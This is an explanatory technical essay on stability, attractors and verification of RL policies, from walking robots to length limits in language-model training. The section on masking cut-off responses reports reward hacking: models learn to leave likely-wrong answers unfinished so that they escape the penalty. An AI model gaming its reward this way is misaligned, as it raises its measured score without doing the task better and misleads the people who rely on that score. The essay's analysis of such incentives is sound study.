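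Other cycles don't depend on resets. Rush, Heckman and colleagues (2023), in *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots*, trained recurrent networks to control a simulated four-legged robot. When they analysed their most robust network without sensory input, they found three fixed points, two of them attracting. While the robot walked, the network's memory circled these points in time with the robot's steps. The network therefore had fixed-point attractors on its own, but settled into a cycle when it was connected to a body moving on the ground.

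Rush and colleagues also disturbed the network's memory mid-stride. The memory returned to its normal activity within half a gait cycle, though some disturbances left the gait ahead of or behind its original timing. A test that compares such a robot with an undisturbed copy at the same moment would show a lasting difference, even though the robot has returned to its normal gait cycle.

*Learning Quadruped Walking from Seconds of Demonstration* (2026) describes the standard test for whether a gait is stable. The test uses a map P from the robot's state when a particular foot hits the ground to its state the next time that foot lands. A steady gait is a fixed point of P. It is stable if every eigenvalue of P's linear approximation there has a magnitude below 1, which means that small deviations shrink from stride to stride. If the largest magnitude is 0.8, about 11% of a deviation remains after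 ten strides. A walking robot is also a hybrid system, but its jumps are foot impacts, which continue for as long as it walks.

### Chaos with a good score

Policies can also settle into motion that never repeats. In *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Young and Pugeault (2024) measured Lyapunov exponents for policies trained with three algorithms (SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3) on seven simulated control tasks. A system has as many exponents as its state has dimensions. The largest is the rate at which nearby trajectories separate, and the sum of them all is the rate at which a small volume of states grows or shrinks.

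The researchers call a system stable if its largest Lyapunov exponent is negative, and chaotic if the largest is positive but the sum is negative. In such a chaotic system, nearby trajectories separate exponentially but stay within a limited region, called a chaotic attractor. They calculated the exponents over 1,000 steps, the length of one episode, without a reset.

On three simple tasks, moving a point mass or balancing a pole on a cart, SAC and TD3 produced stable behaviour. This fits the rewards, which favour holding a fixed position. Dreamer V3's behaviour was mildly chaotic and kept moving within a region of high reward. All three algorithms produced chaotic behaviour on the four harder tasks, which used a two-legged walker and a cheetah-like robot. The largest Lyapunov exponent was zero for an agent that took no actions, so the policies introduced the chaos.

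A policy can score well even when its motion is chaotic. A walker trained to stand with Dreamer V3 earned an average reward of 973 out of a possible 1,000, yet its largest Lyapunov exponent was 0.169, a rate at which a difference of 0.0001 grows to 1 in about 55 steps. This is possible because the reward does not depend on most details of the movement. If it depends mainly on keeping the torso high and upright, two copies of the robot can shift their feet in completely different ways and both score well.

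In a simpler case with the same property, an agent's distance from its target doubles at every step but folds back whenever it would exceed 1 cm. Nobody could predict the agent's position for long from an imperfect measurement, but it would always stay within 1 cm of the target.

A policy with a high average reward can still do badly in some runs. On the harder tasks, the sequence of rewards was chaotic too. When Young and Pugeault changed the initial torso angle of a walking robot by 0.0005 degrees, its movements diverged after about 50 steps and the total reward varied considerably.

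They then trained Dreamer V3 with an added penalty on how far its predicted futures spread apart. The largest exponent fell on six of the seven tasks but became negative only for the point mass. On the standing task it dropped from 0.169 to 0.065, and the reward stayed high at 962.

To identify a chaotic attractor, their classification must also require that trajectories stay bounded, because a negative sum of Lyapunov exponents doesn't guarantee this. The map (x, y) → (2x, y/10) has a positive largest exponent and a negative sum, so areas shrink to a fifth at every step, but any nonzero x doubles each time and grows without bound.

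Whether the walker's long-run behaviour is an attractor depends on which variables belong to the state. Young and Pugeault include the torso's horizontal position, which keeps growing if the robot keeps walking. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) draws a similar contrast between a controller that keeps water at a set level and a robot that should travel as far as possible. The controller's states settle into a stationary distribution, but the robot's distance should not. Leaving out the walker's horizontal position is reasonable on flat ground, where it doesn't affect the robot's movements, but would be a mistake if there were a wall ahead.

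### Clocks and random policies

For a time-aware policy, the state has to include the clock. *Combining Trajectory Optimization, Supervised Machine Learning, and Model Structure* (2017) does this for walking robots whose controller repeats a timed pattern. It adds a variable that rises steadily and resets to zero after each period. The reset does not change the robot's physical state. The rules of the combined system do not change with time, so engineers can use the return-map test on it.

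The clock and the body need separate reset rules. If both reset every 300 steps, the diving hopper that Pardo and colleagues trained can settle into a cycle of hopping and diving. If only the clock resets, the hopper never hops again after its first dive.

When a policy chooses its actions at random, its stationary distribution is more informative than the smallest set of states the agent never leaves. Suppose a corridor agent moves right with probability 0.9 and left with probability 0.1 in every cell, with no endings or resets. In the long run, it divides its time between cells 1 to 4 in the ratio 1 : 9 : 81 : 729, so it spends 89% of its time in cell 4. But it also visits every other cell infinitely often, so the smallest set it never leaves is the whole corridor, as it is for the coin-flipper.

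*Defining optimization*, an overview by agent theory researchers, suggests that optimization is in a sense impossible in ergodic systems, because trajectories eventually spread out over the state space. It also suggests that optimization may be a temporary property of a trajectory. This describes the corridor with resets well, since the agent heads for cell 4 within each episode but makes no lasting progress across episodes. It is less convincing for the agent that moves right 90% of the time. That agent's process is also ergodic, but the agent returns to cell 4 after every departure and spends most of its time there.

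### What a short run can hide

Every test for an attractor stops after a finite number of steps, and a short run can be misleading, as Ger and Barak (2025) show in *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments*. They trained recurrent networks in 50-step episodes to push a sliding mass to a target and hold it there. The networks could observe the mass's position but not its velocity.

Early in training, the networks learned to push back in proportion to the distance from the target. This lowered the error within the episode, but the mass overshot, and each swing was larger than the last. If the push is k times the distance, the eigenvalues of the closed loop are

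1 ± i√k

The eigenvalues have magnitude √(1 + k), which is above 1 for every positive k, so no policy of this kind can hold the mass at the target.

With k = 0.01, the swings grow by only about 0.5% per step, but they exceed 1,400 units by step 1,000. Over the first 50 steps, the policy still looks like a clear improvement. It keeps a mass that starts at the target with a speed of 1 within about 13 units, while the same mass would drift 50 units away if nothing pushed it.

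Longer training solved the problem. The networks learned to infer the velocity from past positions, and the eigenvalues of the combined system of network and mass fell below 1 in magnitude. Ger and Barak could not see this change from the network's eigenvalues alone.

*React to Surprises* (2025) reports a similar failure with another kind of learned controller. Partway through training, controllers that seemed to stabilise the system over the training horizon became unstable in longer runs. A finite-time Lyapunov indicator can also miss this kind of instability, because it describes only the steps over which it is measured.

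### When the word applies

Li and colleagues apply "attractor" directly to episodic agents, and they have a good case for the system they describe, because training runs episodes in a loop, the memory carries over, and the combined state usually returns after a small disturbance.

Each episode has finitely many steps, and the designer adds the absorbing state or the reset that extends the process beyond them. This is a strong reason to doubt that a system with an absorbing end has a real attractor, since the attractor there is only a way of recording that the episode has ended. It doesn't rule out attractors in systems with resets. If a worker carries a delivery robot back to its depot after every trip, the loop of trips and returns is a physical process and can have an attractor like any other.

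The word "attractor" arguably applies only to a stated system. The statement has to cover what happens after an episode ends, what the clock does, which variables count and how large a disturbance the system should withstand. People who disagree about whether a policy has an attractor can then run the same test.

Flint requires an optimizing system to recover from disturbances, and whether a system appears to do so depends on how the end of an episode is modelled. If the end is an absorbing state, the system meets the requirement trivially, because the notation keeps the state at "ended" even if somebody carries the real agent away from its goal. If episodes reset, the recovery may have nothing to do with the policy. A hopper that falls every 100 steps is upright again at the start of each episode, so the loop returns to hopping after every fall. Without resets, the same robot falls once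 and stays down.

Anyone who plans to leave a policy running should therefore push the agent and let it run on without a reset. Recovery is evidence that the closed loop returns to some state or set of states, but not that it returns to the goal. In the corridor, an agent that steps back and forth between cells 3 and 4 recovers from every push as reliably as one that stays in cell 4. *Defining optimization* counts attractors as optimization, though of a "boring" kind, and focuses mostly on agents. On that view, both corridor agents belong to optimizing systems, one with cell 4 as its target and the other with cells 3 and 4.

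## Establishing that a policy holds its goal for all time

A test run stops after finitely many steps, so it can't show that an agent will stay at its goal indefinitely. A mathematical proof could, but only if the policy does stay there. Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee this, because it maximises return, and a policy can have the highest possible return without staying at its goal.

### An optimal policy that leaves its goal

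Suppose the state of a system is a single number x, and the goal is x = 0. Left alone, x doubles at every step. The agent can add any number u, so the next state is

x′ = 2x + u

Each step costs x² for being away from the goal and u² for effort, and the agent minimises the discounted sum of these costs. In a problem of this form, the lowest achievable cost from x is V(x) = px² for some number p. The agent therefore chooses u to minimise

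x² + u² + γp(2x + u)²

Write q for γp. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives

u = −2qx/(1 + q), so x′ = 2x/(1 + q)

The state shrinks only if q is greater than 1. Putting the optimal u back into the cost gives p = 1 + 4q/(1 + q), which rearranges to

q² + (1 − 5γ)q − γ = 0

At q = 1 the left side equals 2 − 6γ. If γ is above 1/3, this is negative, so the positive solution lies above 1 and x goes to zero. If γ is below 1/3, the solution lies below 1 and x grows forever under the optimal policy.

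| γ | Optimal action u | Next state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | −0.62x | 1.38x |
| 0.3 | −0.92x | 1.08x |
| 1/3 | −x | x |
| 0.5 | −1.28x | 0.72x |
| 0.9 | −1.58x | 0.42x |

At γ = 0.3, an agent at x = 1 could move to zero immediately, for a total cost of 5. Holding x at 1 costs 2 per step, or about 2.86 in total after discounting. Letting x grow by 8% per step costs slightly less, about 2.84, because it saves effort now and discounting shrinks the later costs faster than they grow.

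The optimal action at x = 0 is zero, so the system stays at the goal if nothing disturbs it. But a nudge of 0.01 grows to 1 in about 60 steps.

The threshold depends on the problem. Few designers use a discount factor as low as 0.3, but for the slower system x′ = 1.1x + u, with a penalty of 100u² on effort, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 0.83.

### How much discounting is safe

Engineers often prove stability with a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the goal, positive elsewhere and lower after every step. The optimal cost V is a natural candidate. If a step costs c, then V(x) = c + γV(x′), so V falls exactly when

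c > (1 − γ)V(x)

Without discounting, the right side is zero, so V falls on every step that has a positive cost. Discounting allows V to stay constant or rise. For example, at γ = 1/3 and x = 1, the step cost is 2 and V is 3, so both sides equal 2 and V stays constant.

Tariq, Barreau and Akhtar (2026), in *Learning Maximal Lyapunov Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Controllers*, cite a 2017 analysis by Postoyan and colleagues for the general point that a discounted value function is a Lyapunov function only under extra conditions. Grüne and Krügel (2021), in *Local turnpike analysis using local dissipativity for discrete time discounted optimal control*, summarise a result by Gaitsgory and colleagues that gives such conditions. It requires strict dissipativity at the best steady state, which means that

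c(x, u) − c* + λ(x) − γλ(x′) ≥ α(distance from x to the steady state)

Here c* is the cost per step at the steady state, and α is zero at distance zero and increases with distance. The function λ accounts for anything the system can store and use later, such as fuel, so that a few low-cost steps away from the steady state don't count as a real saving.

Under this condition, if γ is close enough to 1, every optimal trajectory converges to a neighbourhood of the steady state, and the neighbourhood shrinks to a point as γ approaches 1. Slightly stronger assumptions give convergence to the steady state itself. One version requires V(x) to be at most C times the lowest possible cost of a single step from x, with C below 1/(1 − γ). In the doubling system C is p, and the requirement holds for γ above 3/4. This requirement is sufficient for stability but not necessary, since the system is stable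 for γ above 1/3.

Discounting can also keep an agent at a steady state that costs more than another it could reach. Suppose staying costs 1 per step, while moving to a state that costs nothing has a one-time cost of 10. Staying forever costs 1/(1 − γ), so the agent should move only if γ is above 0.9. Without discounting, it would always move if the horizon were long enough. Grüne and Krügel show that an optimal trajectory near a higher-cost steady state can converge to it for a range of discount factors. The factor must be high enough to make approaching that state worthwhile, but low enough that leaving for a lower-cost one isn't worthwhile. For some problems, no discount factor meets both conditions.

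### The turnpike

In a task with a time limit, even an undiscounted optimal policy may leave the best steady state at the end. An optimal path approaches that state, stays near it for most of the run, and moves away in the last steps. Economists know this pattern from growth models as the turnpike property, after a type of American motorway. A driver on a long trip similarly joins the motorway, stays on it for most of the distance, and leaves near the destination. Kolokoltsov and Yang (2012), in *The turnpike theorems for Markov games*, trace the first turnpike theorem to Dorfman, Samuelson and Solow.

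In the classical theorem, for every distance ε there is a number of steps T₀ such that, in any run of length T ≥ 2T₀, the path stays within ε of the steady state from step T₀ to step T − T₀. The path therefore spends at most 2T₀ steps farther than ε from the steady state, however long the run is.

The doubling system shows this if it has to start and end at x = 1, without discounting. The cheapest path in a long run is very nearly

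1, 0.38, 0.15, 0.06, …, 0.06, 0.15, 0.38, 1

Six of the states are more than 0.1 from zero, whether the run lasts 20 steps or 2,000.

If the final state is not penalized, the agent stops making an effort at the end. With many steps left, its best action is −1.62x, which shrinks x to 38% of its value. With two steps left, its best action is −x, which keeps x where it is. On the last step it does nothing and x doubles, because effort is still penalized but the resulting state is not. The hopper's final dive is a more dramatic case of the same effect.

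An infinite discounted task has no last steps, so the planned departure from the steady state does not occur. Kolokoltsov and Yang describe theorems in which the optimal path converges to the steady state once the discount factor is high enough. Weaker theorems show only that the path eventually stays within a distance ε of the steady state, and a smaller ε requires a discount factor closer to 1.

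The guarantee is weaker for trained policies, which are at best nearly optimal. Grüne and Krügel show that if a trajectory's total cost is within δ of the optimum at the start, its remaining cost at step k is within δ/γᵏ of the optimum. At γ = 0.99, a gap of 0.01 at the start allows a gap of 1 after about 460 steps. Their theorem guarantees that a nearly optimal trajectory stays near the steady state for most of a finite period, and a longer period requires a smaller δ.

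### Testing a trained network at its goal

Whether a trained policy holds its goal against small disturbances depends on two properties that can be checked without a long run. The policy's action at the goal must keep the system there, so that the goal is a fixed point of the closed loop, and small deviations from the goal must shrink.

The second property requires the same eigenvalue test as a walking gait. Near the goal, the closed loop's linear approximation is a matrix A that maps each small deviation from the goal to the deviation one step later. The goal is stable if A's spectral radius, the largest magnitude among its eigenvalues, is below 1, although deviations may grow for a few steps before they shrink toward zero. The goal is unstable if the radius is above 1, and the test is inconclusive if it is exactly 1. For a policy with memory, the deviation has to include the memory state.

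Tariq and colleagues applied this test in November 2026 to policies that turn an object to a target orientation or move it to a target pose (position and orientation). The reward was higher the closer the object was to its target. They point out that training for return guarantees neither property. Nothing in training forces the network to output exactly zero at the goal, so they calculate its output there and subtract it from the output everywhere. This offset correction makes the goal an exact fixed point.

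The correction can't make an unstable goal stable. Suppose a policy changes a small error e by 0.02 + 0.1e − 50e³ at each step. The error settles at about 0.083. Subtracting the offset of 0.02 makes e = 0 a fixed point, but each step now multiplies a very small error by about 1.1, so the error grows until it settles at about 0.045 or −0.045.

The researchers trained 48 policies, using four algorithms, three random seeds and four settings: rotations in the plane, rotations in space, and each of these combined with changes of position. After the correction, 39 passed the stability test, which requires an estimated spectral radius of at most 0.99. The nine that failed included all six policies trained with SAC and TD3 on rotations in space combined with changes of position. Those six had settled near the goal without reaching it, and after the correction the goal was an unstable fixed point.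 The test estimates A numerically, so passing it is strong evidence of stability but not a proof.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, had already found a similar gap between score and stability on the cart-pole. Their neural network and a decision tree that copied it both earned a perfect reward of 200, but neither was stable. The reward only required the pole to stay above a certain height. They then trained another tree to copy a classical controller designed for stability. This tree scored the same 200, and they proved it stable under a polynomial approximation of the physics, from any start with position, angle and both velocities within 0.03 of the goal.

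### The second fixed point on a rotation group

A stable goal doesn't attract every starting state. For rotations, Tariq and colleagues prove that a corrected policy with a stable goal must have at least one other fixed point, so the policy never reaches the goal from at least one starting orientation.

For rotations in the plane, the possible orientations form a circle. If the goal is at the top, the policy has to turn the object clockwise when it is just to the left of the goal and anticlockwise when it is just to the right. Between these two points, going around through the bottom of the circle, the action changes from clockwise to anticlockwise. If it varies continuously, it must be zero somewhere on the way, and an object with exactly that orientation doesn't move. If this is the only other fixed point, objects on either side of it turn away from it, but those that start very close to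 it turn slowly at first.

In higher dimensions the proof uses the Lefschetz fixed-point theorem, which assigns +1 or −1 to each fixed point if none is degenerate. The sum of these values depends only on the shape of the space if the closed-loop system can be continuously deformed into one where nothing moves. Gradually shrinking every movement to zero deforms these systems in this way. For rotation groups the sum is 0. A stable goal contributes +1 or −1, so it can't be the only fixed point. The argument assumes a continuous policy and movements of limited size. It doesn't show that a second fixed point exists when the object can also change position, because that space is unbounded.

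Tariq and colleagues estimate a policy's basin of attraction, the set of starting states that lead to the goal, using the undiscounted sum of squared distances to the goal along the policy's future path. If the goal is stable, this sum is finite exactly for the states in the basin, and each step lowers it by the current state's squared distance to the goal. They train a network to approximate the sum, then look for a level that trajectories stay below if they start below it.

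For 31 of the 39 policies, the resulting region filled the whole area tested. For pure rotations, that area included errors of up to 157.5 degrees. The researchers formally verified the regions only for rotations in the plane. In the other cases, they tested random samples and searched for counterexamples.

A region is also valid only for the particular closed loop it was calculated for. When the researchers simulated actuators that pushed along slightly wrong axes, the original region no longer met its conditions in 21 of 32 cases. Every sampled start in the original region still converged, but the argument for the policy's stability no longer applied. The researchers could calculate a new region without retraining the policy.

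### Proofs over unbounded time

A proof can cover infinitely many steps by using an inductive invariant, a set of states that contains every starting state and that no step leads out of. If the goal condition holds throughout the set, it holds forever. In the doubling system at γ = 0.9, each step multiplies x by 0.42. One step takes any x between −0.1 and 0.1 to a value between −0.042 and 0.042, so a system that starts within 0.1 of the goal stays there. It stays there even if every step also adds a disturbance of up to 0.05, since 0.042 + 0.05 is below 0.1.

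Neural networks make such sets hard to find, and early proofs often covered only short runs. Bastani and colleagues wanted to prove that a cart-pole policy would never drop the pole while moving to the right, but they considered only the first ten steps and used a linear approximation of the physics. The proof took 1.5 seconds, but it doesn't cover later steps.

The same paper did prove an unbounded property for a simplified game of Pong, in which a paddle has to keep a ball from hitting the bottom of the screen. If a ball that starts in the upper half always returns there within 40 steps, the agent never loses, because the same argument applies after each return. The first check found that the paddle oscillated and could miss the ball when it started near the edge of the screen, even though the decision-tree policy had a perfect score over 50 test games. The proof succeeded after the researchers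 either changed one part of the tree or made the paddle slightly longer.

In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) extended unbounded proofs to more properties of policies with memory. They included the memory in the state and searched for an invariant in two ways. One search starts from the initial states and repeatedly adds the states reachable in one more step until no new ones appear. The other starts from all conceivable states and applies the closed loop repeatedly until every remaining state satisfies the property.

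Three recurrent policies were tested on the cart-pole, starting with the cart at the centre and the pole upright. The cart had to stay within 1 unit of the centre, and the pole had to stay within an angle limit, which was varied between 4.5 and 18 degrees. A policy with two layers of 16 units was proved to keep the pole balanced indefinitely. A policy with one layer of 16 units was shown to fail this requirement at every angle limit. A policy with one layer of 32 units was harder to settle, and some checks were unfinished after 10,000 seconds.

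Two details limit the positive result. The researchers approximated the cart-pole's physics with piecewise linear functions, so the proof covers the real equations only if it also allows for the approximation error. The formula as printed also bounds the pole's angle on only one side, although the researchers describe the property as keeping the pole balanced.

Hosseini and colleagues prove that checking a property over a fixed number of steps is always possible in principle, but that the unbounded problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can decide every case. Their method can therefore return "unknown" however long it runs.

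### Reaching a goal and staying there

A guarantee about a goal can mean several things, and the temporal logic that Hosseini and colleagues use keeps them apart. With G for "the agent is at its goal", ◇ for "at some point" and □ for "always from now on", the main cases are:

- ◇G: the agent reaches the goal at some point.
- □◇G: however long the run has lasted, the agent will be at the goal again.
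- ◇□G: the agent eventually reaches the goal and never leaves it afterwards.

Suppose the goal in a corridor is cell 4. An agent that steps back and forth between cells 3 and 4 satisfies ◇G (it reaches the goal at some point) and □◇G (it always returns to the goal), but not ◇□G (it eventually stays at the goal forever). An agent that stays in cell 4 satisfies all three. A single path can disprove ◇G if it returns to an earlier state without having visited the goal. If the state includes everything that affects the future, the agent can repeat that loop forever.

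When outcomes are random, the natural guarantee is a probability. Let h(s) be the probability of ever reaching the goal from state s. It equals 1 at the goal, and everywhere else it is the average of h over the possible next states. In the Queue of Cars problem, overtaking gains a slot 80% of the time and changes nothing 10% of the time, and otherwise the car crashes. With no time limit,

h(slot) = 0.8h(next slot) + 0.1h(slot)

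so each slot multiplies the probability by 8/9. Over nine slots, a driver who always overtakes reaches the exit with probability (8/9)⁹, or about 35%.

This calculation sets h to 1 at the goal, so the result doesn't depend on what the policy does there. A guarantee that the policy reaches the goal therefore doesn't show that it stays there, and neither does an episode that ends on arrival. For example, the corridor agent that moves right 90% of the time reaches cell 4 with probability 1. The chance that it then stays there for ten steps is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and the chance that it stays forever is zero.

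A policy that has a fixed chance of leaving its goal at each step, however small, will eventually leave. Disturbances with no upper limit, such as Gaussian noise, will eventually push even a stable closed loop out of any bounded region. The useful guarantees are then the probability of staying at the goal for a stated time, or the share of time spent there.

Random testing can support such probabilities but can't rule out failure. For 93 of the 94 closed loops that Tariq and colleagues evaluated, none of a million fresh random states both lay in the estimated region and violated its conditions. This gives 95% confidence that such states make up less than about three in a million of the area sampled. The agent might still reach them more often than random sampling would.

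### Limits of current methods

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, July 2026) finds that most mature tools check a single decision, such as whether a small amount of sensor noise could make a robot drive into an obstacle. Checking a whole trajectory requires a model of the environment, and most methods assume that the model is known or accurate, though a real robot encounters wear, disturbances and changing conditions.

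Errors in the calculation also build up over time. Fast methods track an upper and a lower bound for each quantity, and the bounds usually widen at every step. Hosseini and colleagues give an example of a small recurrent network whose output is always exactly zero. Simple bounds allow it to be as high as 1 after one step, 2 after two and 3 after three. Exact methods avoid this, but their computing time grows quickly. In a task where two or four agents had to move to landmarks, the checking time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps, and the longest check covered nine steps.

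Policies with memory raise a further problem, because the calculation has to cover every memory state that could arise. Marzari and colleagues note that the usual approximations include states that no real history would produce. A check may then report a failure that can't happen, or be too conservative to prove anything.

According to the survey, current methods also have trouble with rare events over long runs and with infinite-horizon behaviour, and there are no standard benchmarks for multi-step verification. Transformers are even harder to verify, because many of the tools require piecewise linear networks and attention isn't piecewise linear. Attention also works on a history of variable length. As long as the policy keeps its full history, the state of the closed loop grows at every step.

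## Length limits and long runs in language models

A language model is a policy whose state is all the text so far, so the state grows at every step. Developers now train these models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. They set a maximum length for each response and cut off any response that reaches it, even mid-sentence. This cutoff is a time-out, but the standard correction for time-outs is often unavailable.

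### A response as an episode

*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual formulation. An episode starts with a prompt, each action is a token, and the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far. When the response ends, a program checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0, with no discounting.

The model ends a response by producing an end-of-text token. Like the STOP action in navigation, this token is available at every step and can't be taken back. If the response reaches the token limit first, the episode ends in a time-out.

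For an agent that uses tools, an episode is a series of turns. In each turn, the model writes code or a command, the environment runs it, and the result becomes part of the state. In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained such an agent on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps. An episode ended when the agent finished or had used 50 turns or about 32,000 tokens. Training adjusted the probabilities of tokens the agent wrote, but not of those the environment returned.

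Unlike the hopper without a clock, a language model has a state that contains everything it has written, so if the limit is fixed, it can in principle learn how much room is left and finish in time. Whether it should depends on whether the limit is part of the task. A training limit of 8K (about 8,000 tokens) usually isn't, because designers choose it to save computation and then test the same model with a limit of 32K or more.

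### What an unfinished answer is worth

Suppose the limit interrupts a derivation that would have led to the right answer 70% of the time. Bootstrapping would use the value of the last state, 0.7, in place of the missing reward. But the reward is usually 0, the same as for a wrong answer, because the program finds no final answer to check. Training then makes the interrupted derivation less likely, although it was going well.

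Bootstrapping needs a value function, and a popular algorithm for this kind of training doesn't have one. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to the same prompt and compares them with one another. If the rewards in the group are r₁ to r_M, every token of response i gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

*Part I* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of common training techniques, explains that this calculation replaces the value function. That leaves no estimate of what an unfinished response is worth. A designer could have the model complete each interrupted response several times and average the results, but that would use up the tokens the limit was meant to save.

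He and colleagues show what a zero reward for cut-off responses does to the objective. For a given prompt, let p be the probability that the response ends within the limit, and q the accuracy of the responses that do. The expected reward is

p × q

If a model finishes 62.5% of its responses within the length limit and gets 60% of those right, it scores 0.375. If it finished every response but got only half of them right, it would score 0.5. Training can therefore raise the score by shortening responses, even if a smaller share of the finished ones is correct.

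This is roughly what happened in their own training. With an 8K limit, about 40% of responses ran over at first. During the first 100 steps, that share fell sharply and overall accuracy rose, but accuracy among finished responses dropped sharply before it began to recover slightly. Part of that drop may be harmless, because responses to hard problems used to run over the limit and now finished, so they counted toward the average.

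### Zero reward, masking and a graded penalty

The main alternative to a zero reward is to ignore cut-off responses. DAPO, a method that Yu and colleagues published in 2025, calls this overlong filtering. The program sets the advantage of every cut-off response to zero, so the response has no direct effect on the model. He and colleagues tested two versions:

- Masking before the group calculation: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of finished responses) / standard deviation of finished responses
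- Masking after it: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of all responses) / standard deviation of all responses

In both versions, the formula applies to finished responses, and cut-off responses get 0. The second version still counts cut-off responses as zeros in the mean and standard deviation.

A graded length penalty lowers the reward gradually as a response approaches the limit. In a simple version with limit L and margin m, a response of n tokens has this amount added to its reward:

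- 0, if n ≤ L − m
- −(n − L + m)/m, if L − m < n ≤ L
- −1, if n > L

With a limit of 8,000 and a margin of 2,000, a correct answer of 7,000 tokens scores 0.5 instead of 1.

The choice matters more than it may seem. Suppose a group of 16 responses contains six correct answers, four wrong ones and six cut-off responses, and that the finished ones are short enough to avoid the graded penalty. The advantages are:

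| Treatment | Correct | Wrong | Cut off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero reward | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Masked before | +0.82 | −1.22 | 0 |
| Masked after | +1.29 | −0.77 | 0 |
| Graded penalty | +1.15 | 0 | −1.15 |

In the "masked before" row, a cut-off response does better than a wrong answer, so the model can avoid the penalty on a problem it will probably get wrong by never finishing. Like the zero in a robot's absorbing state, the zero for a cut-off response is not neutral. Masking after the calculation weakens this incentive, because finished responses then have an average advantage of about +0.46. The graded penalty creates the opposite incentive, since stopping with a wrong answer is better than running into the limit. This penalty makes sense only if the limit is part of the task.

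The results fit this arithmetic. When He and colleagues masked before the calculation, accuracy among finished responses rose, but the share of cut-off responses grew steadily and overall training accuracy fell. They regard this as reward hacking, in which a model raises its measured reward without doing the task better. Masking after the calculation gave results between those of masking before it and those of a zero reward.

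Cut-off responses also have a disproportionate influence on training, because He and colleagues average the loss over tokens rather than responses. An 8,000-token response that hits the limit counts twice as much as a finished 4,000-token response.

### Where the evidence on masking conflicts

He and colleagues found no lasting benefit from masking. They trained models with an 8K limit and tested them with a 32K limit, which few responses reach. All three treatments had the same accuracy on AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition. With the zero reward, the average response in their main training run shrank from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400 with comparable accuracy. The model could still use more room later, since response length and accuracy both rose as soon as they increased the training limit to 16K. They therefore kept the zero reward.

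Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, came to a different conclusion. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters in stages with limits of 8K, 16K, 24K and 32K, and at each stage compared masking with a penalty for cut-off responses. Masking clearly helped at 8K, where about 30% of responses ran over at first. It helped less at 16K and made almost no difference at 24K. At 32K, the model trained without masking did better. These are the scores after the 32K stage, in per cent:

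| Training and test limit | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Masked, tested at 32K | 70.2 | 62.3 | 52.0 | 45.1 |
| Not masked, tested at 32K | 71.4 | 63.5 | 53.5 | 48.0 |
| Masked, tested at 64K | 72.4 | 64.5 | 53.5 | 45.7 |
| Not masked, tested at 64K | 73.0 | 64.8 | 54.5 | 48.7 |

The mathematics results are weak evidence. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* gives a standard deviation of 0.7 points for a score on AIME 2024, so the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 1.0. A gap of 1.2 or 0.6 points could easily be chance. The gap of about three points on the second set of programming problems is more convincing.

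An earlier project, DeepCoder, had suggested that masking prepares a model for responses longer than those in its training. The table gives this limited support. The masked model gained slightly more from the move to 64K on three of the four tests, but it still scored lower on all four.

*Part I* offers a reason why the best treatment might change with the limit. In experiments with 8-billion-parameter models, it also found that masking helped substantially at 8K but much less at 20K. Many of the responses cut off at 8K contained long but reasonable work, while those cut off at 20K more often repeated themselves or never ended. Masking at a short limit therefore keeps good reasoning from being penalized, while at a long limit it mostly spares responses that deserved the penalty.

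This doesn't explain why He and colleagues saw no benefit at 8K. They used a different starting model and different training problems. The first stage of AceReason-Nemotron used relatively simple questions, most of which a larger model could answer in 2,000 to 4,000 tokens. None of the three studies varied these factors separately.

A short limit can also be useful when it isn't part of the task. The training stage with an 8K-token limit shortened AceReason-Nemotron's average response from over 5,000 tokens to about 4,000 and lowered its AIME 2025 score from 48.4% to 44.6%. After further training at 16K, the model reached 56.7%, while one that skipped the 8K stage levelled off at 51.8%. The researchers suspect that the short limit taught the model to reason more compactly, which left room for harder problems.

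### Responses that repeat without ending

*Part I* looked at the responses from instruction-tuned models that exceeded the limit. The share of these that repeated themselves and failed to end grew during training without masking, but fell and stayed low with masking. The paper concludes that penalizing cut-off responses had made the model worse at predicting the end-of-text token.

This is surprising, because a penalty discourages endless repetition and a mask doesn't. The way the share is calculated may be part of the explanation. Suppose 100 responses run over the limit and 20 of them are repetitive. If training shortens the other responses so that only 20 of those 80 still run over, the repetitive share rises from 20% to 50%, even though there are still 20 repetitive responses. Masking removes the pressure to shorten the others, which would keep the share low. Counting repetitive responses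 per thousand responses, including those within the limit, would show whether the model had become worse at stopping.

A length limit could still plausibly make a model worse at stopping. A cut-off response contains no end-of-text token, so a penalty makes its tokens less likely without indicating where the response should have ended. If the model seldom finishes a very long response, it gets little direct training in stopping late.

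### Endings the agent did not cause

An episode in which an agent runs code can also fail because of a fault in the computers around the agent. Pu and colleagues score an episode 0 if the agent writes an infinite loop that lasts until the turn limit, or uses up its own memory. If the server fails, for example because another episode on the same machine used too much memory, they remove the episode before calculating advantages.

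Group normalization makes this precaution important. Pu and colleagues sampled 32 attempts at each task. Suppose 31 succeed and a server fault ends the other. If the program scored that attempt as 0, its advantage would be −√31, or about −5.6, against +0.18 for each success. The server fault would then produce the strongest training signal in the group. With that attempt removed, all the rewards are equal, so the group correctly has no effect on training.

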